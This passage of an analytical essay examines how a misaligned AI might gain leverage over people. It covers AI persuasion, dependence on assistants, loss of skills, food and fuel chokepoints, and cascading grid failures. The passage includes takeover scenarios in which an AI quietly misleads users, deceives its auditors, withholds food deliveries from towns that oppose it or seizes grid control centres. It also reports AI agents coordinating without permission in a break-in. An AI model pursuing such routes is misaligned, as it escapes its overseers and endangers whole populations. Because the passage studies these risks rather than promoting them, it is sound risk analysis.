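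In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

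If a crew's confidence behaved like these opinion ratings, which is a large assumption, the immediate effect would lower its estimate from 70% to about 57%. The chance of having enough boats would then be 67%, and the fleet would stay in port. With only the effect that remained after ten months, the chance would be about 88%, and the fleet would sail. A persuader would therefore need to reach people shortly before they decide. An assistant that people consult every day can do that, but a stranger who argues with them once usually can't. Hackenburg's participants were also paid to have a long conversation, and outside an experiment many people would have stopped reading.

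An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, gave 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, some with an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved towards the summary's emphasis by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries of harms also reduced support for related policies, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on it.

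Suggestions made while people write can have a similar effect. In an experiment described in Waldron (2023), *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as those who wrote alone. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work to issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' own attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias didn't prevent this, and that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did.

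People also often leave an assistant's wording unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually very slightly. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, but people would probably also leave in place a promise that the assistant had slightly weakened.

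In all of these experiments, a person decided which way the AI should try to influence users. The experiments are good evidence that someone who controls an assistant can influence its users, but they don't show whether a model would do so for reasons of its own.

### When access stops

Italy provides the best natural experiment on losing an assistant. Its data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Many Italians turned to tools that disguise a user's location. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a later analysis of many more programmers, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while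 experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time of the ban, so a cutoff today would disrupt more work.

Ordinary outages are shorter. ChatGPT was partly down for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025, which was too short to test whether people would switch for good.

OpenAI came close to providing a better test in 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a programming tool, in August, and on 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, proposing 12 November as the cutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and that it didn't trust Elon Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It would also give Cursor no new models before the cutoff. Michael Truell, a co-founder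 of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes several ways around the cutoff. Users could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account, though autocomplete and some other features wouldn't work with it. They could also install OpenAI's programming assistant inside Cursor. Or they could switch to another company's model, which most must have done already, because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

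The cutoff never happened, so nobody knows how quickly users would have moved. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access for Cursor, now called Grok Build, on the day of the deadline and announced a new agreement with stronger safeguards on 2 December. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained the reversal. Cursor seems to have gone about three months without OpenAI's newest models, and it managed because rival models were available on the same screen.

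Providers also routinely withdraw models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would stop working for software developers on 11 December 2026. Programs still using them would get an error, and customised versions would stop on the same day. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), developers can fix most programs by changing the model's name in the code. That is easy with six months' warning and a working replacement from the same company, but a hostile AI would offer neither.

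### Skills that people stop practising

People can switch assistants quickly only if there is another one to use. Otherwise they have to do the work themselves, and they may have become worse at it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22%. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so this isn't conclusive, but the doctors were experienced and the drop happened quickly.

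In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam than those who never had one. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, which suggests that how people use an assistant matters a lot.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this kind of reliance could become irreversible without any AI trying to gain power. Firms and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As in MIRI's essay, competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI. Once people expect a job to be automated, they stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. Opting out also becomes harder as more of life passes through AI,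 which Kulveit and colleagues compare to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

The argument so far explains why people would rely on AI, but the claim that they couldn't reverse this depends mainly on their losing bargaining power. Governments funded by oil revenue need little from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Citizens who wanted to rely less on AI would then be appealing to institutions that no longer needed them. Using the state to protect people's incomes could make this worse, because people would become dependent on a government that needed them less.

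Lost skills alone would probably not be permanent. Suppose a profession stops training people and 10% of those who can do the work unaided leave each year. After 22 years about a tenth of them remain. If each can train k new people a year, and the trainees can then teach others, then

retraining time = ln(1/r) / ln(1 + k),

where r is the share of skilled people who remain. With k = 2 and a tenth remaining, restoring the original number takes about two years. If only a hundredth remain, it takes about four. Surgeons and power engineers need far longer than a year to train, so the real times would be several times greater, but they become infinite only if nobody is left to teach.

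So people could probably relearn the work. Paying for it while competitors kept using AI would be harder. That obstacle might disappear in an emergency, since a hospital with no working AI has no cheaper alternative to its staff, but two years is far longer than a hospital can wait.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is reasonable for the recent past but less safe over the decades that a whole society might need to lose its skills and bargaining power. If progress stalled in some trades, people would have reason to keep training for them.

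### Many products, fewer models

For now, most users can change assistants in minutes, and organisations with suitable computers can run an open-weight model that no provider can withdraw. Models also differ in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, while others made far less accurate ones. Checking an important answer with a second assistant therefore gives some protection.

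The protection is weaker if both assistants run on the same model. Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Even before the purchase was complete, SpaceX said it was training a model with Cursor and would release it in both companies' programming tools. A user who switched tools to escape a bad model might find the same model in the other one.

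Separate models can also share a flaw, because developers use similar data and methods. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that Naaman worries about large numbers of people using one biased model. Several models with the same bias would have much the same effect, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the bias.

### The company and its model

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX is evidence about a company's control over its products. OpenAI could decide who got its models and use that decision to bargain. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could add to this power, because suppliers could decide which positions their models would argue for even if everybody had equal access. They call the consequences hard to predict, though, since cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. A company also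 has owners, customers and a legal address, so SpaceX could negotiate with OpenAI, and a court or a regulator could have given either of them orders.

Unlike the company that runs it, a model has no contracts it could cancel. To steer users against the company's wishes, it would need to pursue the same aim in millions of separate conversations, most of which don't share a memory, without the company noticing. OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they could communicate through a message board and were trying to solve test problems. There is no public evidence that a model has secretly steered large numbers of ordinary users towards a goal of its own.

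The closest precedent was an accidental change in ChatGPT's behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. Users complained at once, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. That response is reassuring about crude changes in behaviour, but people would have much less to complain about if a model weakened one promise in fifty.

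A model's provider can normally replace it if it misbehaves, so the model could gain lasting control only by deceiving or disabling the provider. It might do this partly by persuading the people who check its behaviour, since they also talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk, but their participants were members of the public with no reason to suspect a hidden aim, so their results are a poor guide to how professional auditors would respond.

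### Working without assistants

Nobody can store an assistant's help for later, so the service itself has zero buffer time. People can fall back on their own ability to do the work. In most jobs that would still be enough for months, because they did the same work without AI a few years ago. A firm that has handed its orders or customer service to agents might have only hours before the work piled up.

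Switching to another assistant takes minutes, but a firm might need days or weeks to move its software to another provider. If every provider failed, organisations that already had the computers could set up open-weight models within days or weeks. Retraining people for work they no longer know how to do would take years.

Meanwhile people could still do nearly everything they did in 2021, though more slowly. They could telephone one another, read the original documents and hold meetings. All of this assumes that they know something is wrong. If an assistant keeps working but quietly misleads them, they have no reason to look for a workaround, and it could take them much longer to find out than to switch.

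## Food, fuel and freight

Food and the fuel that moves it differ from the inputs discussed so far because people can't put off eating for a week. If their assistants stop working, they can do the job themselves or postpone it. Someone who cuts off a city's food only needs to keep it cut off for longer than the city's stocks last, not for years, and hungry people may agree to things they would otherwise refuse.

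### Stocks, and the nine-meal saying

The table gives typical sizes for the main stocks. Those for shops and warehouses are the least certain.

| Stock | Roughly how much |
|---|---|
| Petrol stations | a few days' sales |
| Supermarkets | 1–3 days of fresh food, a week or two of packaged food |
| Distribution centres | a few days of fresh food, a few weeks of packaged food |
| British households | 3 days of food that needs no cooking, in two homes out of three |
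| National oil reserves | at least 90 days of net imports in most rich importing countries |
| World grain stocks | about a third of a year's use, around half of it in China |

The household figure comes from a survey quoted in *Government must engage more with households, communities and industry*, by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. The *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024*, from Defra, the ministry responsible for food, says that many businesses hold little stock and rely on just-in-time deliveries. Some firms now keep more in reserve, but Defra has no good data on how many.

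The earlier formula for buffer time gives a rough idea of how long these stocks would last. Suppose a city has ten days of food in its homes, shops and warehouses. If a third of the usual deliveries still get through, the food lasts 15 days, and if people also eat a third less than usual, it lasts 30. These figures assume that people would share the food evenly, but in practice they wouldn't.

There is little evidence that order breaks down after three days without food supplies, despite the old saying that only nine meals separate mankind from anarchy. Puerto Ricans went without power for months, and many went short of food and water, yet their society held together. Three days is about as long as most British households could manage without shopping or cooking, and roughly how soon governments start to panic. Nobody knows how people in a large modern city would behave after a month with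 no deliveries at all, because no such city has gone through this in peacetime.

### Britain in September 2000

A few thousand farmers and lorry drivers nearly brought Britain to a halt in a week. They were angry about fuel tax, and French protesters had just won concessions by blocking ports and refineries. *Explaining the Fuel Protests*, by Doherty, Paterson and colleagues, traces the British protest to a meeting at a Welsh livestock market on Thursday 7 September. Somebody there suggested blockading the Stanlow oil refinery in Cheshire, and about 150 people set off that night. They knew so little about the refinery that they had to use their mobile phones to find out which gate to block.

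By Saturday, protesters had reached every major refinery and depot in Wales and in the north and west of England. By Tuesday they had blocked six of Britain's eight refineries and more than half of the petrol stations had shut, according to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report*. Petrol stations failed first because the busiest needed up to three deliveries a day. Buses and some trains followed. Hospitals cancelled routine operations, and one in Hull ran out of stitches. By Wednesday some shops had no bread or milk, and several supermarkets were rationing food.

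Panic buying made this worse. The grocery chain Spar said its food sales had risen by 300%. Britain had roughly 24 million cars, so if each driver had bought an extra 20 litres, they would have taken 480 million litres, or three to four days' worth of the country's road fuel. The petrol and bread would still exist in people's tanks and kitchens, but the ambulance service would have to compete for the remaining fuel with motorists whose journeys weren't urgent.

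The protesters used little force. At Stanlow they moved their vehicles off the road after six hours because of the fire risk. Deliveries stopped mainly because tanker drivers wouldn't cross the picket lines. Some drivers sympathised with the protesters and others were afraid. Oil companies and unions reported 183 cases of intimidation. The oil companies did little to get the tankers moving, and at some sites they let protesters use their canteens and toilets. The Independent quotes the home secretary, Jack Straw, as finding it weird that the terminal entrances were clear by midweek but the oil still wasn't coming out. The police were reluctant to make arrests, and an opposition spokesman told the House of Lords that polls showed about 90% of people supported the protesters (Hansard, 2000).

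The protest ended within hours of the worst shortages. On Wednesday night, union officials at the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland persuaded drivers to go back to work, in convoys with two or three people in each cab. The Stanlow protesters separately decided to go home, having done far more damage than they intended. They gave the government 60 days to cut fuel tax. On Friday, between three-quarters and nine-tenths of petrol stations were still short of fuel, depending on the count, and some areas needed up to two weeks to recover. Continuity Forum puts the cost at more than £1 billion, roughly a thousandth of that year's GDP.

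When the 60 days ran out, the same tactics failed. The government had made small tax concessions, threatened to use the army, and agreed emergency plans with the oil companies, unions and police. The farmers and hauliers had also fallen out. Only about 500 people walked to the final rally in London.

The case supports the concentration premise well. Britain's fuel passed through so few depots that a small group could cut most of it off in five days, almost by accident. The case supports the control premise much less. The protesters never had fuel to give or withhold, and the blockade lasted only as long as drivers, companies and police cooperated. A misaligned AI could not count on their sympathy, though it could frighten drivers. There was little violence in 2000, and Doherty and colleagues think drivers probably stayed off the road because they feared what might happen. Surprise also helped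 the protesters, since ministers had to choose priority petrol stations during the crisis and the list contained mistakes. By November ministers had a plan, so an AI trying to cut off fuel this way might get only one good attempt.

### Companies that stopped their own deliveries

A cyberattack can interrupt fuel supplies just as a picket line can. On 7 May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. As far as anyone knows, they didn't reach the equipment that runs the pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline down to stop the attack spreading. It paid a ransom of more than $4 million and restarted the pipeline after about five days. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel, and as in Britain, panic buying emptied many of them before the missed deliveries would have.

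In June 2025 a cyberattack hit United Natural Foods, a distributor that supplies about 30,000 shops in North America and is the main supplier of the Whole Foods chain. The company took its ordering systems offline and needed about three weeks to restore the main ones. Its warehouses were full of food and its lorries worked, but staff had to process orders by hand, and some shops had empty shelves. The company estimated it lost $350–400 million in sales.

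Few customers went hungry, because they could shop elsewhere. The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) similarly found that Britain still had enough food overall when attacks disrupted the retailers Marks and Spencer and Co-op in 2025, as it did during the pandemic and after the invasion of Ukraine. This was mostly because companies quickly found other suppliers. The report also notes that Britain has never faced an event that made the whole supply chain fail. Attacks on one company at a time are therefore weak evidence about an AI that could interrupt several large distributors at once.

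### Ships that could go another way

Ships can usually sail round a blocked route, as the closure of the Suez Canal in March 2021 showed. The container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the canal for six days. Around 400 ships were waiting by the end, and clearing them took about five more days. Oil prices rose by about 6% in a day but soon fell back, and some European factories and shops got their goods late.

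The Red Sea has been dangerous for much longer. Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking ships there in November 2023, and most container lines switched to the route round southern Africa, which adds about ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe. If a voyage takes 40 days instead of 30, the same fleet can carry only three-quarters as much in a year. The price of sending a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam roughly quadrupled in two months. But the goods arrived, and Defra concludes that the diversion had limited consequences for British food. Egypt suffered most, because its income from canal fees fell by more than half.

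The Strait of Hormuz is different because much of what leaves the Gulf has no other way out. UNCTAD (2026), the UN's trade and development agency, reports that traffic fell by 97% after the war with Iran began, from 129 ships a day in February 2026 to single figures in early March. Some Saudi and Emirati crude oil can reach other coasts by pipeline, but liquefied gas and most fertiliser can't. Gulf Industry's *Hormuz shipping disruptions expose global supply chain risks* (2026) reports that in April exports of liquefied gas were down 95% and exports of urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, were down 83%.

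Hardly any grain passes through the strait, which carries only 2% of the world's seaborne dry bulk cargo, including grain (European Commission, 2026). The closure affects food slowly, through fuel and fertiliser. In *Strait of Hormuz disruptions may boost food inflation*, Erkul and Seker (2026) interviewed the chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in June. The price of urea had risen 55% and oil 50%, but wheat only 8% and maize 9%. He explained that stocks from the last harvest were holding food prices down.

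Poorer importers ran short first. Labia (2026), in *As the Strait of Hormuz blockade continues, a food crisis looms*, describes fuel shortages and rationing in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines within two months. Four of Bangladesh's five urea factories have been shut since March because they run on imported gas, according to EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global harvests in 2027* (2026). In Egypt, the price of a sack of urea rose from about 270 Egyptian pounds to more than 1,500, and farmers began switching to crops that need less of it. India had enough money and notice to arrange supplies from elsewhere, including 1.3 million tonnes of another fertiliser in May.

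By late September crude oil exports were nearly back to normal, but diesel and petrol shipments were at 58% of their pre-war level, and only eight ships carrying urea left the Gulf that month. The Houthis had declared a blockade at the southern end of the Red Sea in July, and *Disruptions across Strait of Hormuz, Black Sea and alternative routes* (Das, 2026) reports that fighting was also disrupting Black Sea trade.

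Even so, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reports that the FAO expected the second-largest cereal harvest on record for 2026. The greater danger is in 2027, when crops grown with less fertiliser will be harvested, possibly after a severe El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others. That is a serious worry for people who already spend most of their income on food. But the closure shows that the world can bring in a good harvest after losing, for half a year, most of the third of its seaborne fertiliser trade that passes through the strait. The other two-thirds never depended on the strait, so the harvest is a poor guide to what would happen if farmers lost all their fertiliser.

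### Farming without industry

In a much worse case, power grids would fail everywhere and stay down, so factories would stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how this would affect maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. Several of the authors work for ALLFED (the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

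The researchers compared farmland that now gets plenty of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery with farmland that gets little. They fitted a statistical model to maps of these inputs, allowing for climate and soil, and used it to predict yields if the inputs disappeared.

| | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for machinery | existing stocks | none |
| Fertiliser and pesticides | about a tenth of normal | none |
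| Irrigation | only where it needs no power | the same |
| Manure | from working animals only | the same |
| Fall in yields, depending on the crop | 15–37% | 35–48% |

The world's diesel stocks hold about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent and farms use about 111 million a year, so tractors could keep running for nearly 16 months if farms got all the diesel and lorries ran on petrol. Fertiliser would run out much sooner, because the surplus in store is only about 12% of a year's use. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75% of their yields, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs now.

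Could people live on what was left? At present roughly 55% of the calories in the world's crops feed people directly. About 36% feed animals, which return around an eighth of that as meat, milk and eggs, and the rest becomes fuel and other products. People therefore get about 59% of crop calories in the end. If all crops did as badly as the worst of the four, 52% of today's calories would remain, and if people ate all of them, they would have

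0.52 / 0.59 ≈ 88%

of their present food. On average that would be enough to live on. The calculation is crude, because it ignores spoilage and assumes that food reaches everyone. Moersdorf and colleagues similarly assume that people would switch to a mostly vegan diet and that some transport would keep working. Without transport, a city surrounded by farmland that had lost three-quarters of its yield would starve even if the world average looked adequate.

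The yield estimates may also be too optimistic. The model leaves out modern seed varieties because there was no good worldwide data on them, and the researchers say this probably leads it to underestimate the losses. According to EnterpriseAM, about half of the world's food depends on synthetic nitrogen, so losing every industrial input at once should cut food production by at least half after the soil's nutrient reserves run down.

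ALLFED and others have proposed several substitutes for ordinary crops, including protein that bacteria make from natural gas, sugar from wood, and seaweed. Most of them need working factories, so they would help more after a volcanic winter than after a loss of power. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a case in which the United States loses all its outdoor crops but keeps its infrastructure. Without industry, Moersdorf and colleagues expect people to rely on older methods, such as using working animals and planting more soybeans, which take nitrogen from the air. They assume one working animal for every five hectares, so the world's roughly 1.4 billion hectares of cropland would need 280 million animals, about a fifth of the cattle alive today. But few of those cattle have ever pulled a plough, and hungry people would be tempted to eat them.

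### Many farms, few depots

One objection to treating food as a chokepoint is that the world has about 600 million farms. An AI could not occupy them, and nobody could block them by closing one strait. The British government seems to have reasoned similarly. The National Audit Office reports that the government lists food as critical to the country but has no individual food sites in its database of critical infrastructure, because the ministry judged none important enough.

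But distant farms can feed a city only if their harvest gets there. That depends on refineries, fertiliser factories, flour mills, warehouses and the software that routes lorries, and there are far fewer of these than there are farms. Defra also notes that some minor ingredients, such as the calcium carbonate Britain gets from France, come from very few places. According to *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (2024), digital tools improve monitoring and deliveries but expose the companies that use them to ransomware.

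The objection holds for growing food but mostly fails for moving it. Road fuel looks like the most vulnerable supply over a few days, and fertiliser over a season or more. People can work around a software failure more easily than a shortage of either, as long as they still drive the lorries. A driver who knows her round can deliver to a shop that the dispatch system has dropped from its list, and a warehouse can take orders by telephone. If companies replace their drivers with automated lorries, an AI that ran the dispatch system could keep most towns fed and send nothing to those that opposed it, and people there could not simply drive to the depot to collect food.

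The same dependence also restrains an AI that still needs human workers, because they eat from the same warehouses as everyone else. Governments that tried for centuries to starve their enemies through blockades didn't face this constraint, because they had their own food.

### Living on what is in store

Without deliveries, petrol stations would run out within a few days, or sooner if drivers panicked. The food in homes, shops and warehouses might feed a city for one or two weeks, and longer with rationing. The world's grain stores would last a few months, but only if ships and lorries could move the grain. Fertiliser stores hold only about 12% of a year's use, so a complete cutoff would reduce even the next crop farmers planted.

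If drivers cooperate, the army or police can work around a blocked fuel depot within days by escorting tankers. Going back to telephone and paper orders takes days or weeks. Ships need one to two extra weeks to avoid the Red Sea. Gulf producers have had no good alternative to Hormuz for most of their gas and fertiliser, and new factories elsewhere would take several years to build. Switching to farming without industry would take at least a year, about as long as the diesel might last.

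While some lorries still run, governments can ration fuel and food, and most work can continue, as it did in Britain in 2000. In a large city with no deliveries, people would spend the second or third week looking for food or leaving, and few would have time to organise anything else. Farming districts could feed themselves for much longer.

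## Failures that spread between systems, and hidden shared dependencies

A blackout can cause a fuel shortage, which can then empty the shops. If failures spread easily between systems, an AI could stop many systems by taking control of only a few points. That would strengthen the concentration premise considerably, and a well-known model in network theory seems to support it.

### Two networks that need each other

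The model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010). It has a power grid and a communication network, each made up of nodes. Every power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer gets its electricity from the same station. Nodes also have links to others in their own network, and a node works only while it belongs to the largest connected group there. A failure spreads in rounds:

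1. A random share of the power stations fails, and the computers that rely on them stop.
2. The grid breaks into pieces. Every station outside the largest piece stops, and so does its computer.
3. The communication network has links in different places, so it breaks up differently. More computers drop out, and their stations stop too.
4. Failures go back and forth until a round removes nothing, or until nothing is left.

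Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the mean number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. If the links are random, a node's chance of having a link to the working group is 1 − e^(−kS). In a pair of networks, its partner needs such a link as well, so

one network: S = p · (1 − e^(−kS))

two networks: S = p · (1 − e^(−kS))².

For two networks, the only solution is S = 0 when p falls below 2.4554/k. Buldyrev and colleagues compare this with a single network, where the threshold is 1/k. With a mean of four links per node, the pair needs about 61% of its nodes to survive the initial failure, while a single network needs 25%. The table follows from the two equations with k = 4.

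| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | none |
| 75% | none | none |

As more nodes fail at the start, a single network declines gradually, but the interdependent pair collapses suddenly when initial failures rise from 38% to 39% of nodes. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes this sudden collapse as characteristic of interdependent networks. If half of the nodes fail at the start, successive rounds of failure leave 40%, 25% and 13% of them working, and then none.

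Hubs, the nodes with the most connections, help a single network survive random failures. They become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node is cut off.

Even so, 39% of all nodes is far more than a few points. The model predicts collapse from small failures only when networks have few links. At a mean of 2.5 links per node, losing 2% of the nodes is enough. Real grids are at least that sparse, but the formula gives impossible results for them. A model of Italy's high-voltage grid has 310 nodes and 361 lines, a mean of about 2.3 links per node. At that mean, the formula requires more than 100% of the nodes to survive, so a random pair of networks this sparse could not work even undamaged. Italy's grid usually works because engineers don't place lines at random.

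### How electricity spreads a failure

In the model, a node stops working when it loses its connections. In a real grid, electricity immediately takes other routes when a line fails, and may overload another line hundreds of miles away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters by removing nodes from computer models of 40 areas of the eastern American grid and comparing the number of lost connections with the size of the blackout in a simulation of power flows.

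The correlation was only 0.48, so lost connections explained less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Many failures that hardly affected the network's shape caused very large blackouts. But Hines and colleagues found some support for the concentration premise. In areas of about 300 to 1,500 nodes, removing the ten busiest nodes cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes.

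Links between networks can also make a grid safer. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) connected a model of the Polish grid to a communication network and made 5% of the nodes fail at random. In two versions of the model, a control centre used the communication network to find overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed. The more nodes it could reach, the smaller the blackouts were, even when losing power could disable the communications. More coupling did harm only in a version where power stations and customers lost their supply as soon as communications failed. The paper calls this version unrealistic because engineers try to prevent such failures, for example by giving control systems batteries.

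*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) describes another model, in which a moderate number of connections between networks works best. A few connections let one network absorb another's overload, which cut the chance of a large cascade by 70% in one case. Too many connections brought in more overload than they relieved.

These results are good evidence against the idea that connecting systems always makes them fragile. But they all rest on the assumption that whoever uses the controls wants to keep the power on. An AI that had seized the control centre could use the same connections to make a blackout worse, so the safety that Korkali and colleagues found depends on people staying in control.

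### Italy, September 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues give the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as a real example of their model. In their account, power stations shut down, internet nodes failed as a result, and this "caused further breakdown of power stations". This differs from the official investigation's account in the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), published by UCTE, then the association of continental European grid operators.

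At 3 a.m. Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity. A minute later, current jumped from a heavily loaded Swiss line to a tree, and the line switched off. A second Swiss line took up much of the load, but it could safely carry it for only about 15 minutes, a limit Swiss operators didn't know about. Ten minutes after the first failure, they phoned Rome and asked for a small cut in imports, which wasn't enough. At 3:25 the second line failed near another tree, and Italy's remaining connections to its neighbours shut down within 12 seconds.

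Italy then had far too little power. Automatic equipment disconnected pumps and customers, but generators kept shutting down, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes later. Engineers restored power to most of the north by 8 a.m. and to the last customers after about 18 hours.

Communications failures made the recovery harder. Some control centres couldn't operate switches remotely, so staff telephoned crews at the substations. At 6:31, three hours after the collapse, the main control centre in Rome lost data from part of central Italy for almost seven hours. UCTE thinks this had little effect on how long the restoration took.

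For their account of the blackout, Buldyrev and colleagues cite *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008). But Rosato and colleagues say only that communications failures hampered the restoration, and they simulate the effect of power failures on the internet, not the effect of internet failures on power. The blackout shows that two trees can cut off power to a country of more than 50 million people, but it isn't an example of two networks bringing each other down.

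The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that the large blackouts that year shared a pattern in which a trivial event, such as a line touching a tree, coincided with other problems, such as equipment being out of service. A patient attacker might wait for such a coincidence, but could not easily predict how far the failure would spread.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas is a better example of two systems harming each other. During a severe winter storm, power plants and gas wells froze. Many of the plants burned gas and some of the wells needed electricity, so failures in each system made the other's worse. According to NBC 5, a Dallas television station, a federal inquiry found that the gas shortage was the second leading cause of the outages, and that power cuts had helped to stop some wells.

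*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid standards organisation NERC, reports that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of action for more than two days. That was nearly half of the Texas grid's record winter demand. Operators cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand to save the rest of the grid, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. The state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

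Simple arithmetic shows how such a loop behaves. Suppose that the cold puts x megawatts of generation out of action, and that every megawatt lost leads to cuts that deprive another g megawatts of fuel. Then

total loss = x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g), if g is less than 1.

An initial loss of 20,000 megawatts grows to 25,000 if g is 0.2, and to 40,000 if g is 0.5. If g is 1 or more, the failure keeps growing until the whole grid is down. In Texas, g evidently stayed below 1, although the grid operator said afterwards that the grid had been within minutes of a complete collapse.

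The loop was also fairly easy to weaken. Many gas companies had never asked their electricity suppliers to treat their equipment as essential, so operators cut its power without realising what it was for. The inquiry recommended protecting gas suppliers during forced power cuts, which would lower g without any new construction. In FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations*, NERC's chief executive called for much better coordination between the two industries. Texans learned about this loop from the disaster, though people can break such loops once they know about them.

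### The nine-substation study

The boldest claim about concentration in a power grid comes from a FERC study that was not meant to be public. *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack* (Smith, 2014), a Wall Street Journal report, revealed the study's conclusion that losing nine of the country's 55,000 substations on a very hot day could black out the entire United States. *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (Physics Today, 2014) gives the total as 45,000. By either count, nine is at most 0.02% of the country's substations.

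*A Few Attacks Could Knock Out U.S. Grid* (2014) reported that FERC used software to simulate the loss of important substations in the eastern, western and Texas grids, which run separately, and that about 30 substations were especially important. The article relied on people familiar with the research and didn't identify the substations. The Energy Department's inspector general said FERC should have classified the study. FERC's acting head, Cheryl LaFleur, said the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility", according to Courthouse News. Both complaints were about disclosure, not accuracy. John Kemp's Reuters column "Snipers Won't Blackout US Power Grid, But Sun May" did reject the scenario.

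Engineers have good reasons to be cautious about the study. Hines and colleagues point out that every model of cascading failure simplifies how operators respond, and that once a cascade begins, the blackout can be almost any size. A result for peak demand on a summer afternoon may not hold in April. A national blackout would also require all three grids to collapse separately, because they exchange very little power.

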